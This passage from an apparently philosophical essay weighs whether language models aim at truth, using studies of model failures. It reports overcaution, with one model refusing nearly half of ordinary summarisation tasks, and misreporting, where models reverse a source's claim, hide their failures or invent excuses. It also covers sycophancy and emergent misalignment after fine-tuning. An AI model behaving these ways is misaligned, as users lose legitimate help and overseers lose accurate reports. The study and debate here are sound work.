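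After preference training, the model reversed the document's claim in nearly half of its summaries. Zahraei and colleagues suggest as a cause that preference pairs often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer. That can't be the whole cause, because in a separate run without safety data, preference training still added 11.5 points to the gap, after supervised fine-tuning had added 8.7.

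Reasoning before summarising made the larger models do worse. Llama 3.1 70B's share of acceptable summaries of disputed documents fell from 69.6% to 54.3%. Claude usually reasoned that the source was misinformation and then evaluated it instead of summarising it.

Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the sensitive documents and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Refusals are a nuisance, but they don't deceive anyone. The reversals are more interesting because the model misreports the document while saying something true about the world. For example, "The study found that vaccines are safe" is false if the study claimed that they are dangerous. Someone trying to tell the truth would report the study's claim and add that it was wrong. The model seems to have learned to favour statements that are true or safe to repeat, even when they misreport the document.

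### Failures that fade

Critics have often used odd errors as evidence of what models fundamentally are, and many of those errors have since disappeared. Owen Queen and James Zou at Stanford University took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, count a finding as expired when no more than a fifth of the original effect remains:

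| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing references, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Invented software packages, errors in specialist fields |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference, judges that favour their own text, uneven random numbers |

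In a 2023 test, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake. Recent models rarely invent any when given the same prompts. The press reported that a finding lasts about 16 months on average. But UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* also quotes a medical AI researcher, Maxim Topaz, who warns that fake references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

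The study found that models now adjust their praise more to what the user has said they like. It does not support the broader claim in some headlines that models have become more sycophantic. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold. One of these was that models give up a correct answer under pressure, for example by agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

When a failure becomes less common, the models may have become better at finding and favouring the truth, or developers may have trained specifically against a well-known failure, which is easy to do when a paper has published the prompts. Targeted training would explain why well-known errors disappear while similar ones remain. For example, invented references are now rare, but Fan and colleagues found that models with web search still often cite a real paper and misdescribe it. Because failures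 can fade, a single odd error is weak evidence about models in general. Anyone who argued in 2023 that a system which invents references can't be trying to say true things would have to withdraw the argument for later models or find a new error.

### Whether odd errors count against trying

Premise 5 holds that a system is trying to say true things if its training marks true answers as desired and the system represents the difference between true and false answers, learns it, and applies it to new questions. The objection from odd errors is that a model could meet all these conditions and still fail in ways that no one trying to tell the truth would.

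Cappelen and Dever, who trace a model's aims to its developmental history, reply that a fallible ability is still an ability. A chess player who blunders a queen can still play chess. They add that the normal conditions for a model differ from ours, so it will fail at some tasks that look easy to us. For example, a person sees ten letters in "strawberry", but a model receives tokens, which don't show their spelling. Asking it to count the letters is somewhat like asking a person about the ultraviolet pattern on a flower.

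This reply works well for letter counting, because the token explanation doesn't depend on the error. Without such an explanation, "normal conditions" can come to mean "wherever the model happens to be right", and then no failure could count against the claim. The reply works less well for summaries, because summarising a page of plain English is a very ordinary task for a chatbot. Nearly all the models could summarise the matching document that they agreed with, so when they failed on the one they disagreed with, they had the ability but didn't use it.

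The reply also addresses the wrong question, because the dispute is about what the model is trying to do. Ability is only part of the evidence for that, and the direction of the errors is a better guide. Someone who aims at the truth but lacks skill will err in all directions. If a model's errors consistently favour what a user likes, what is safe to repeat, or what hides a failure, then describing the model as aiming at that other target will better predict its next error.

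The referee who questioned the rates of emergent misalignment also argued for a weaker description of this sort. Betley and colleagues had written that what matters is the intent perceived in the training data. The referee called this unjustified anthropomorphism and suggested that a request for insecure code for teaching is simply a strong contextual cue that overrides the change training would otherwise make. The inoculation experiments mostly support the referee. An instruction to be evil and an instruction to speak Spanish limit the spread in the same way. The explanation in both cases is how probable the instruction makes the answer, which doesn't require the model to perceive any intent.

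The weaker description, that "the model gives answers like the ones that training favoured", predicts nothing until we know which answers count as alike. Surface similarity is not enough, since insecure code looks nothing like praise for Nazis. The surveyed experts had this description available and still failed to predict the result. Describing the model as having a malicious character correctly groups the code with the praise, even if no such character exists. "Trying to say true things" might be useful in the same limited way, as the description that best predicts a model's answers to questions on which truth and the known proxies disagree.

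By that standard, most of the odd errors count against the earlier premises rather than premise 5. A model that reverses a source has learned something other than the truth about its subject, so premise 3 fails for that task. A model that conceals its failures doesn't favour the true answer when nobody can check, so premise 4 fails in that case. A model that further training has made malicious is a different system from the one its developers released, so its behaviour isn't evidence about the original.

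The prime number is a harder case. Suppose a model satisfied premises 1 to 4 for questions about the world and gave true answers to nearly all of them, but invented an excuse when a user showed it that one answer was wrong. The four premises allow this, because they cover how the model chooses an answer and not what it does after learning that the answer was false. But on the adjustment reading, someone trying to say true things corrects a mistake and checks whatever produced it. Premise 5 therefore needs another condition, which developers can test directly. When a model gets good evidence that it was wrong, it has to change the claim and either explain the error truthfully or admit that it doesn't know the cause.
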